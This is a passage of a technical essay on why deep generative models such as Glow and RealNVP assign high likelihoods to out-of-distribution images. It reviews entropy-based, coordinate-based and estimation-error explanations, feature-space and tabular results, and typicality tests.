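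The approximation is crude because a quadratic is accurate only near x₀, while real images can lie far from the average image, and the two sets' means differ by up to 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that assuming a quadratic log-density is the same as assuming the model is a single normal distribution. A single wide normal distribution peaks at the average image, which may not resemble any training image. If the data instead form several tight clusters, an image near the centre of a cluster should resemble the training images there.

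Kamoi and Kobayashi tried to build this in by replacing the flow's standard normal p_Z with a mixture that had one component per class. They trained on two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and scored MNIST digits. With Glow, the mixture made the digits much less likely, raising their negative log-likelihood from 1,372 to 2,680. But when they trained Glow with the ordinary p_Z on a single class, the figure was only 1,595 for sneakers and 1,792 for trousers. Digits still get high likelihoods when the training set has one class, so forcing separate clusters into one normal distribution is not the whole problem.

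### The smallest example

The reversal can occur without images or neural networks. Zhang and Wischik let P be N(0,1) and Q be N(0,ε²) with a small ε, the same narrow alternative used earlier to distinguish OOD inputs from outliers. Samples from Q cluster near zero, where the density of P is highest, so on average they get a higher log-likelihood than samples from P, even though p(x) is exactly right.

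The AUROC of the low-density test has a simple formula. Let X be a draw from P, and write a draw from Q as εZ, where Z is an independent standard normal variable. The test ranks the pair correctly when the OOD draw is farther from zero, that is when |X/Z| < ε. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution, which gives

AUROC = (2/π) arctan ε

With ε = 0.5, the AUROC is about 0.30. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test flags |x| > 1.96 and catches about 9 in 100,000 draws from Q. The best test for this Q flags inputs close to zero, and its AUROC is 0.70. Always flagging inputs close to zero would not help, because the test would then miss a Q wider than P. Nalisnick and colleagues' *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) later proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

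### Entropy and divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with an identity that holds for distributions of any shape. Let m(x) be the density or probability that a model M assigns to x. Adding and subtracting log q(x) inside the average gives

E_Q[log m(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log (q(x)/m(x))] = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖M)

The entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q(x) over draws from Q, and is low when Q concentrates on few or predictable inputs. KL(Q‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A detector should respond to the divergence, since it measures how badly the model fits the OOD inputs. The average log-likelihood combines the divergence with the entropy, which does not depend on the model.

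The same identity applies to P. Subtracting one from the other shows that OOD inputs score higher on average whenever

H(Q) + KL(Q‖M) < H(P) + KL(P‖M)

If the model is perfect, KL(P‖M) is zero, and the ranking still reverses when the entropy of Q is lower than that of P by more than the divergence. For the normal distributions above, every term has an exact value (in natural logarithms):

| ε | H(Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Average log p(x) under Q | AUROC of the low-density test |
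|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.11 | 0.81 | −2.92 | 0.70 |
| 1 (Q = P) | 1.42 | 0 | −1.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.32 | −1.04 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.88 | 1.81 | −0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | −3.19 | 4.11 | −0.92 | 0.006 |

As ε shrinks towards zero, the divergence grows without limit, so by that measure Q becomes as different from P as we like. The entropy falls slightly faster, and the average log-likelihood keeps creeping up. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative because densities can exceed 1.)

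A minority of inputs could in principle give OOD data the higher average log-likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when OOD inputs must score higher in most comparisons with ID inputs. If the average OOD log-likelihood exceeds the ID average by μ > 0, and the variances of the two log-likelihoods sum to σ², a random OOD input outscores a random ID input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In high dimensions this probability can approach 1. Suppose each of 3,072 independent coordinates follows N(0, 1) under P and N(0, 0.9²) under Q. With one coordinate the AUROC would be 0.47, slightly worse than chance. With all of them μ is 292 and σ² is about 2,544, so the AUROC is at most 0.03 and almost every comparison is reversed.

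Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not run experiments, and the entropy of a set of images is difficult to estimate, but the results for Glow provide a bound. By the identity, the average number of bits a model uses for SVHN cannot be less than SVHN's entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow trained on SVHN averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so the entropy is at most about 2.06. Their Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.389 on the same images. The divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or roughly 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model fits SVHN very badly, but SVHN images still score well because their entropy is so low.

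The 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 are the sum of its entropy and the model's error, and the experiment does not measure the two separately. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue from appearance that CIFAR-10 is far more complex and so presumably has higher entropy. This is plausible, and the likelihood does correlate with how far an image file can be compressed. They also accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation, because if P and Q had disjoint supports and the model were perfect, KL(Q‖M) would be infinite and the average OOD log-likelihood would be minus infinity, which does not happen with real models.

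Subtracting the log-likelihood of a second model is a possible remedy. The entropy of Q appears in the identity for both models' averages, so it cancels and leaves only a difference between two divergences.

### Raising the entropy with noise

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, try instead to change the entropy of the inputs. They first added normally distributed noise to SVHN images only, then scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. When the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01 (between two and three of the 256 brightness levels), the AUROC was close to 1.

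This fits the entropy account, since adding independent noise always raises the entropy of a continuous distribution. But noise also changes the divergence from the images to the model, and a flow trained on smooth photographs may fit noisy ones badly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Adding noise also can't be used for detection, because choosing which inputs to add it to requires already knowing which ones are out-of-distribution.

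Their practical method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), chooses the amount of noise from the input itself:

1. A ResNet-152 classifier already trained on ImageNet converts every ID training image into a feature vector, which the detector stores.
2. For a new image, the detector finds the highest cosine similarity s between its feature vector and any stored one. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are the same.
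3. The detector adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − s) to the image. An image with s = 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with s = 0.70 gets 0.12.
4. The flow computes the log-likelihood of the noisy image, and the detector flags low values.

Kim and Yoon tested SPEM on ten pairs of image sets with ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual networks. The table gives the AUROC for five of these pairs, along with the result of using the similarity s without the flow.

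| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The likelihood column shows that the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal is just as severe in a newer flow. On FashionMNIST, however, ResFlow correctly ranks most digits below the clothing, whereas the 2018 Glow ranked them above it. Kim and Yoon also enlarged the images and copied the grey channel three times, so the flow was not the only change, but the reversal evidently depends on more than which two image sets are compared.

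SPEM improves greatly on the raw likelihood, but most of the improvement seems to come from the similarity. On nine of the ten pairs the similarity alone does at least as well as SPEM, and on the tenth it scores 0.0003 lower. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats the similarity alone. They also gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, and this scored 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They take this as a sign that entropy rather than content governs a flow's likelihoods. A simpler reading is that the flow's score falls as the noise gets stronger, so the score mostly reflects the similarity that set the noise level.

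One experiment tested whether the flow contributes anything to SPEM by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that separated ID from OOD inputs only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.82 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, so the flow did add information. But the plain likelihood scores 0.997 on that pair, so the noise in the random numbers hurt detection far more than their weak signal helped. The experiment also used only pairs on which the likelihood already works, so it gives little evidence about pairs where the likelihood ranks OOD inputs above ID ones.

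### Density depends on the coordinates

Bishop's justification for the density threshold makes its assumption explicit. According to Zhang and Wischik, he treated detection as a choice between two densities, one for the training data and one for novel data. Because he knew nothing about the novel data, he gave it a constant density, and flagging inputs with low density under the training distribution is optimal against that uniform alternative. But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is not uniform in another.

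Take a single pixel whose brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density p(x) = 2x under P, so bright pixels are more common than dark ones. We could equally well record x² or x⁴, since either determines x. The change-of-variables formula gives the density in each case:

| Recorded quantity | Its density | When x = 0.2 | When x = 0.9 | Flagged at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.4 | 1.8 | x < 0.22 |
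| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 | no basis for a choice |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | 12.5 | 0.62 | x > 0.97 |

All three rows use the same pixels and exactly correct densities, yet the first detector flags the darkest pixels and the last flags the brightest. Each detector corresponds to a different alternative distribution. A distribution uniform in x⁴ consists mostly of bright pixels, so a test designed against it should flag those. A distribution uniform in x² is P itself, so no test can distinguish it from P.

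Le Lan and Dinh show that this freedom is almost unlimited. Let p be any density that is positive on a convex region, and let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Then some invertible change of coordinates gives each point x the new density s(x). Their construction changes only the last coordinate of x, stretching it by the factor p(x)/s(x) at each point. Dividing the old density p(x) by this factor gives the new density, s(x). Choosing a constant s makes the density uniform on the new region, and choosing an s that is low where p is high reverses the ranking. A change of coordinates can also alter which points count as typical.

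Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of any two chosen points but leaves the overall distribution, such as a standard normal, unchanged. An engineer who maps images to a standard normal and measures each one's distance from the centre therefore cannot assume that the farthest images are the strangest.

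Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer however we describe its inputs, provided that the description loses no information. Changing the units of a sensor, for example, should not alter whether an object is anomalous. Multiplying all brightness values by a constant doesn't affect how density ranks the inputs, since it changes every density by the same factor. Stretching some brightness ranges more than others can change the ranking, and this is common in imaging. Le Lan and Dinh mention the tuning of camera sensors and high-dynamic-range processing as choices that nobody makes with anomaly detection in mind.

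Coordinates also affect the entropy explanation. Changing coordinates leaves the divergence between two distributions unchanged, but it adds the average logarithm of the stretching factor to the entropy of each. For continuous data, then, whether CIFAR-10 has a higher entropy than SVHN depends partly on the choice of pixel brightness as the unit of measurement.

When a model assigns a probability, rather than a density, to each possible digital image, relabeling the images one for one does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over to this case, though they note that similar arbitrary choices arise in how we divide the world into discrete values. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete images, and it too scored house numbers above CIFAR-10 images, so uneven stretching cannot fully explain what Nalisnick and colleagues found.

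### Inputs outside the support

None of this matters for inputs outside the support of P. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that such inputs stay outside the support in any coordinates. An invertible, differentiable change of coordinates multiplies the density at each point by a positive factor, so a density of zero stays zero. Le Lan and Dinh's proofs do not cover this case because they assume that p is positive everywhere.

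Le Lan and Dinh defend the assumption by pointing out that even the slightest normally distributed noise in the images would make both densities positive everywhere, so the supports would overlap completely. This is correct, but with very little noise, the density of P at a typical house number would be extremely small. Raising it above the density of an ordinary CIFAR-10 image would require an equally extreme stretching of the coordinates, far beyond what any camera setting produces. The reply of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore holds in practice for inputs well away from the training distribution, even if the supports are not strictly disjoint. Le Lan and Dinh's argument is stronger for alternatives that overlap substantially with P, such as unusual but possible sensor readings.

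Either way, the reply holds only for the true density. A flow with a normal p_Z assigns a positive density to every image, including those that could never occur, so its ranking depends on the coordinates even where the true density's ranking would not.

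## How much of the likelihood failure is estimation error

Two things could explain why a flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives images of house numbers a higher density than test images of animals and vehicles. The true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs may have a high density at house numbers, in which case a perfect model would rank the images the same way. Alternatively, the true density there may be zero, in which case the model is wrong.

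The true distribution of CIFAR-10 images could have a high density at smooth images, such as pictures of house numbers, and still almost never produce one. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a small enough region can have a very high density and hold almost no probability. Smooth images fill only a tiny part of the space of all images.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that likelihood fails because of estimation error. Part of their argument is that the rival explanation requires CIFAR-10 and SVHN to have overlapping supports. This would be odd, because no test could then separate the two datasets without error, and a wrong model could detect SVHN's house numbers better than the true density does.

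Both consequences follow, but they are less damaging than they sound. Take the earlier example of 3,072 independent coordinates that follow N(0, 1) under P and N(0, 0.9²) under Q. The supports overlap completely, and P's true density is almost always higher at an input from Q than at one from P. Yet a threshold on the squared distance from the origin misclassifies only about 2 in 100,000 inputs from either distribution. People's ability to easily tell house numbers from animals is therefore no evidence against overlapping supports.

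Their more direct argument relies on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that the two supports are disjoint, in which case any density the model assigns to SVHN would be an error. This assumption is plausible but untestable, because we cannot tell from a finite sample whether a probability is zero or just very small.

### How little error it takes

Estimation error could make these models rank OOD images above ID images, even though they fit new ID images well and never seem to generate house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate this with a discrete example. P is uniform on a million points, so each has a probability of 10⁻⁶. A model takes 1% of the probability from each of these points and spreads it evenly over 10,000 points outside the support. Each outside point gets 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, while each ID point keeps 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every outside point outscores every ID point.

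With the true distribution, the low-likelihood test has an AUROC of 1. With this model it has an AUROC of 0, even though 99% of the model's samples are valid and its average negative log-likelihood on ID data is only about 0.01 higher. If there are fewer outside points, an even smaller error is enough:

| Points outside the support | Probability moved to them | Average negative log-likelihood on ID data |
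|---|---|---|
| None (true distribution) | 0 | 13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 13.8156 |

The example applies to real images if the OOD support is much smaller than the ID support. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it may be, because far more pixel combinations give a textured image than a smooth one. At the extreme, only about 17 million of the 256³⁰⁷² possible images of 32 by 32 pixels are a solid colour.

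In the Glow results in the previous section, the divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model was at least about 1,000 bits per image, so the model makes a typical house number at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the SVHN distribution does. This suggests that the model assigns all house numbers together a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. Moving that probability to other images would not measurably change the model's fit to new ID images, and nobody would ever see a house number among its samples.

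This also means that ID data can't settle the dispute. Whether the true distribution gave house numbers a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or zero, no dataset would contain one. A model's density at house numbers must therefore come mostly from something other than evidence about house numbers.

### What flows learn from images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model's architecture and training procedure. They prove that the training likelihood does not determine the density at OOD images. For any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, another density has the same value at every training image and is as high as we like at the OOD images. They construct it by keeping the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moving the remaining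 probability to tiny balls around the OOD images. The resulting model would be useless because it would give almost every new ID image a density of zero. The discrete example is more worrying because its model also fits new data well.

They study the layers of flows such as RealNVP and Glow, which use the copied half of the values, x_a, to shift and scale the other half, x_b:

y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) × exp(s(x_a))

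A neural network computes t and s. The volume term is the sum of the values in s, so it increases with the scale factors. But larger factors also move y_b further from zero, which lowers its density under the normal distribution p_Z, unless t nearly cancels x_b. The layer can therefore achieve a high likelihood only if the network can predict the hidden half of the image from the visible half.

Suppose the network predicts a pixel's brightness with an error of 0.01. The best scale factor is then 100, which turns the error into 1. If the error is 0.2, the best factor is 5, which also gives 1. The density at the mapped point is the same in both cases, but the volume term makes the likelihood of the easily predicted pixel 20 times higher.

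Kirichenko and colleagues identify two ways in which a flow can make good predictions on images unlike its training data, and one is to use neighbouring pixels. Many layers hide alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so a hidden pixel is next to visible ones that usually have a similar colour. A small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST easily predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits. Its scale factors were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour, which explains why simple images score so well.

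The other way is for one layer to pass information to the next. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image and trained a RealNVP with three such layers on FashionMNIST. When given a digit, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two predicted their hidden halves almost perfectly. A network trained only on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from the bottom, so the first layer must have encoded the top half into its changes to the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. The researchers suspect that the same thing happens with standard masks, where it is harder to see.

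Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, measured how far such local detail accounts for Glow's likelihoods:

- They scored each pixel by how common its difference from the average of its neighbours was, and added up the logarithms. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihoods from a full Glow.
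- Small Glows trained on patches of 8 by 8 pixels gave likelihoods with a correlation above 0.95 with those of the full model.
- They combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks much more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other.
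- Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small pictures, ranked images almost identically. The correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of models.

The last result is surprising because a Glow trained on house numbers and one trained on animals and vehicles should assign high likelihood to different images. If the two supports are disjoint, perfect models would each assign zero density to images from the other's distribution, so the agreement between their likelihoods is strong evidence of a shared error. If the supports overlap, the true densities might also agree to some extent, because an image's fine detail takes thousands of bits to encode and the object's identity takes only a few. In both cases, the likelihood contains very little information about what the image shows.

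### Changing the layers or the training objective

If inductive biases cause the reversal, changing the architecture should weaken it even with the same training data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested different masks in RealNVPs of the same size, trained on FashionMNIST or CelebA. With a checkerboard mask, MNIST scored higher than FashionMNIST, and SVHN scored higher than CelebA. Masks that hid half the image improved the ranking, but the OOD images still scored higher on average. The researchers then divided the image into quadrants and had each layer predict one quadrant from the previous quadrant, so information from a quadrant had to pass through several layers before it could help predict that quadrant. With this mask, FashionMNIST scored higher than MNIST on average, and CelebA scored only slightly below SVHN.

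They also restricted the networks that compute s and t by passing their information through a narrow layer. On FashionMNIST, narrowing this layer to as few as 10 values lowered the likelihood of the digits but barely changed that of the clothing. The same change helped on CelebA, but SVHN again had a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which process each neighbourhood of pixels in the same way, with fully connected layers. The new model fit FashionMNIST far worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. The convolutions that help Glow model images well evidently also contribute to the reversal.

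A less drastic option keeps the trained Glow and uses only part of its likelihood. Glow processes an image at three scales and sets aside half of the remaining values after each of the first two, so its log-likelihood is the sum of three terms. The first two mostly reflect local texture, while the last reflects larger shapes. Using the last term alone raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes, the AUROC rose only from 0.517 to 0.600.

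Changing the training objective also works if suitable OOD images are available, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of OOD images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximise the likelihood of one image set and push the likelihood of another below a fixed level. The flow separated the two sets clearly, so it has the capacity to tell them apart. But a model trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

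A broader set of OOD images can help with this. Schirrmeister and colleagues penalised their CIFAR-10 Glow when it gave images from 80 Million Tiny Images a high likelihood relative to a second Glow trained on that collection. The penalty raised the AUROC of the plain likelihood against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.955.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath repeated the experiment of pushing down the likelihood of OOD images with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, and found that it did not worsen the fit to ID data. They conclude that models without the reversal exist and fit equally well, but that ordinary training does not find them. They suspect that maximum likelihood is partly responsible, along with the architecture, because it severely penalises a model for giving too little probability to real ID images but barely penalises it for spreading a little probability elsewhere. I find this convincing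 as an account of training, but it doesn't show that the true density at house numbers is low. Even if the true distribution gave house numbers a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a model that gave them less would not fit ID data measurably worse.

### Better density models are not reliably better detectors

In two experiments described earlier, one with Glow and one with a mixture of normal distributions, a model that fit the ID data worse was the better detector. This is evidence against estimation error as the cause, because we might expect such a problem to shrink as density models improve.

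Li and colleagues trained RealNVPs of different sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the lowest likelihoods on new faces were poor detectors. As the fit to new faces improved, the AUROC first rose and then fell.

They then tested the Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using its diffusion loss as the score. It detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up images of textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them. The flows could similarly predict the pixels of unfamiliar images, but this model has no coupling layers.

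*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) also reports the original reversal in a diffusion model, which gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-10 pixels.

These results are compatible with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who say themselves that a good fit to new data is not sufficient for detection. But in practice they narrow "estimation error" to error in regions with almost no probability, which the usual measures of model quality do not capture. An engineer should therefore not expect a better generator to fix the problem on its own.

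### Likelihoods of features instead of pixels

Another approach is to keep the likelihood and change what it describes. An encoder, a network already trained on other images, turns each image into a feature vector, and the density model learns the distribution of these vectors. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with RealNVP and an EfficientNet classifier trained on ImageNet:

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on features |
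|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The feature vectors have 1,792 values, compared with 3,072 for the pixels. That reduction is probably too small to explain the improvement, so what the values represent must matter more than how many there are.

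Ding and colleagues tested the idea at a larger scale with a diffusion model of the features. To compute a likelihood, they follow a deterministic path from each feature vector to noise. The log-likelihood is the log density of the noise plus the total change in log volume along the path, a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula. The diffusion model trains in about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

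The experiments used ImageNet as the ID data and OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD data. They used encoders trained without class labels and compared the likelihood with two simpler scores: the distance to the nearest training features, and the size of the feature vector's component outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

| Encoder | Likelihood, average AUROC | Nearest-neighbour distance | Size outside the main directions | Likelihood on iNaturalist |
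|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.414 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Changing the encoder shifts the average AUROC by almost 0.3, compared with about 0.03 at most for changing the score. With MAE, the likelihood ranks most iNaturalist photographs above ImageNet, so the reversal can also occur in feature space. MAE's features may work so poorly here because it learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, which resembles the task that flows perform on pixels. But the encoders also differ in other ways, including DINOv2's far larger training set.

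Features that separate one kind of OOD input from ID data may also separate another kind poorly. Ding and colleagues used microscope images of healthy tissue as ID data and images containing tumours as OOD data. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on pathology images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed and that the problem is image space. Their results support the second claim better than the first. Likelihood works in a good feature space, but so does a simple distance, and most of the improvement comes from the encoder. The result also fits the argument that density depends on the coordinates. An encoder is a drastic change of coordinates because it discards information, in this case much of the fine detail that dominates pixel likelihoods.

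### Why tables cause less trouble

Tables of measurements differ from images in that each column usually has its own meaning, and there are far fewer columns than an image has pixels. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, used all 47 tables in ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection tasks. For each table, they trained a flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies.

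The flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods Kim and colleagues compared. It fell below 0.5 on only one table, a yeast dataset (0.465). Eight of the other 13 methods also scored below 0.5 on that table, so it seems difficult in general. Kim and colleagues tuned every method to maximise its average AUROC over the same tables, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic, but the tuning does not obviously favour the flow.

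They also propose a definition of the counterintuitive failure that allows for difficult data. A table counts as a failure only if most other detectors beat the likelihood and every one of these wins exceeds a set margin. No table met this definition at any margin in their main test, where the smallest was 0.3. The rule is lenient because a single narrow win is enough to rule a table out. On the yeast data, seven methods beat the likelihood, but one did so by only 0.0002. The largest wins are more informative, and no method beat the likelihood by more than 0.17 on any table.

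A more flexible density model did not help here either. The flow was NICE, an early design whose layers shift values without scaling them, and it did better overall than the more flexible RealNVP.

Kim and colleagues attribute the success partly to low dimension. When the lower entropy of Q causes a reversal, small differences per coordinate add up, as in the earlier example with 3,072 independent coordinates, so the reversal gets worse as the dimension grows. They tested this by reducing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and training RealNVP on those:

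| ID data | OOD data | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |

Reducing the dimension weakens the reversal, as they predicted, but does not remove it. Every AUROC that starts below 0.5 is still below it with 30 components. The high AUROC in the last row also moves towards 0.5, as we would expect if the reduction simply discarded information that distinguishes the two sets.

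Their other explanation is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than the pixels of an image. They measure this by dividing the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in, by the number of recorded values. The ratio is 0.4% for CIFAR-10 (11 out of 3,072) and 0.2% for SVHN. It is between 42% and 81% for three of the tables, which record satellite images, gamma-ray measurements and waveforms. Fewer relationships between columns would give a flow fewer opportunities to predict one value from another on unfamiliar data, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' account.

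But the ratio can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also tested the flow on features that an encoder extracted from images, and it reached an AUROC of 0.953 on a CIFAR-10 task. Those features had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23 out of 512, or 4.5%, which is about 12 times the ratio for the pixels but roughly a tenth of the ratio for the satellite table. The SVHN features had a similar ratio, 3.5%, but the AUROC was only 0.584.

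## Typicality and other tests of fit

A detector can flag inputs whose likelihood is too high, such as house numbers that a model scores much higher than most of its own test images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns this idea into a test. Nalisnick and colleagues start from the fact that the most likely input can be one that almost never occurs. Their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried but never generated one.

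Information theory describes the inputs that do occur with the typical set. A sequence of N independent draws from P belongs to it if

|−(1/N) Σₙ log p(xₙ) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p over draws from P, and ε is a small constant. As N grows, the average over the sequence converges to H, so almost every long sequence is typical. For a single image the formula reduces to the typicality statistic |−log p(x) − H|, and large values are suspicious.

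A single image is a sequence of length one, so the theorem about long sequences does not apply to it directly. Nalisnick and colleagues treat the image as a long sequence of coordinates. This works if the coordinates are independent, because then log p is a sum of thousands of independent terms and stays close to its average. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so the likelihoods of real images can vary much more.

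### A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions

Let P be the standard normal distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values. Then −log p(x) is half the squared length of x plus a constant, and the typicality statistic is

½ | ‖x‖² − 3,072 |

The squared length of a draw from P is a sum of 3,072 terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so its mean is 3,072 and its standard deviation is √6,144, or about 78. Draws therefore lie in a thin shell about 55.4 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but the region around it is so small that draws practically never land there.

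Shrinking every coordinate by a tenth gives the alternative Q used earlier and multiplies all squared lengths by 0.81. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Input | Squared length | −log p(x) | Typicality statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from P | 3,072 ± 78 | 4,359 ± 39 | below 77 in 95% of draws |
| Draw from Q | 2,488 ± 63 | 4,067 ± 32 | 292 ± 32 |
| The origin | 0 | 2,823 | 1,536 |

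At a false alarm rate of 5%, the low-likelihood test flags inputs with squared lengths above about 3,200. Draws from Q have squared lengths about 11 standard deviations below that threshold, so the test ranks them as less anomalous than almost any ID input. The typicality test flags inputs whose typicality statistic is above 77, which includes nearly all draws from Q.

Flagging both long and short vectors reduces power when the shift is small. If the coordinates shrink by 1%, the typicality test detects about 12% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, while a test that flags only short vectors detects 19%. Half of the typicality test's false alarms are long vectors, but the shrunken inputs are rarely long.

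Averaging over several inputs can recover the lost power. The average squared length of 25 draws from the same distribution has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single draw's squared length, so the typicality test detects the 1% shrinkage in about 98% of batches of that size.

### The test of Nalisnick and colleagues

The published test works on batches of M images:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images to estimate H.
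2. Draw M images at random, with replacement, from a held-out set of ID images. Compute the distance between their average −log p and H.
3. Repeat step 2 K times and use the 99th percentile of the distances as the threshold.
4. Compute the same distance for a new batch of M images, and flag the whole batch if it exceeds the threshold.

Steps 2 and 3 are a bootstrap, which resamples the available data to estimate how much a statistic varies. They take place before deployment, but each batch size needs its own threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues used 5,000 held-out images and K = 50. The 99th percentile of 50 distances is close to the largest of them, so the false alarm rate should be nearer 2% than 1%. In their main experiments, the rate ranged from 0% to 5%.

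The table shows the share of batches that the test flagged when it used Glow. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces, in the same format as MNIST.

| Glow trained on | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
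| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

These results apply to a camera that has been moved to a street and now photographs only house numbers. They apply less well to a camera that sends one house number among 24 ordinary photographs, because that image contributes only a twenty-fifth of the average. A detector that judges each input separately has to use M = 1.

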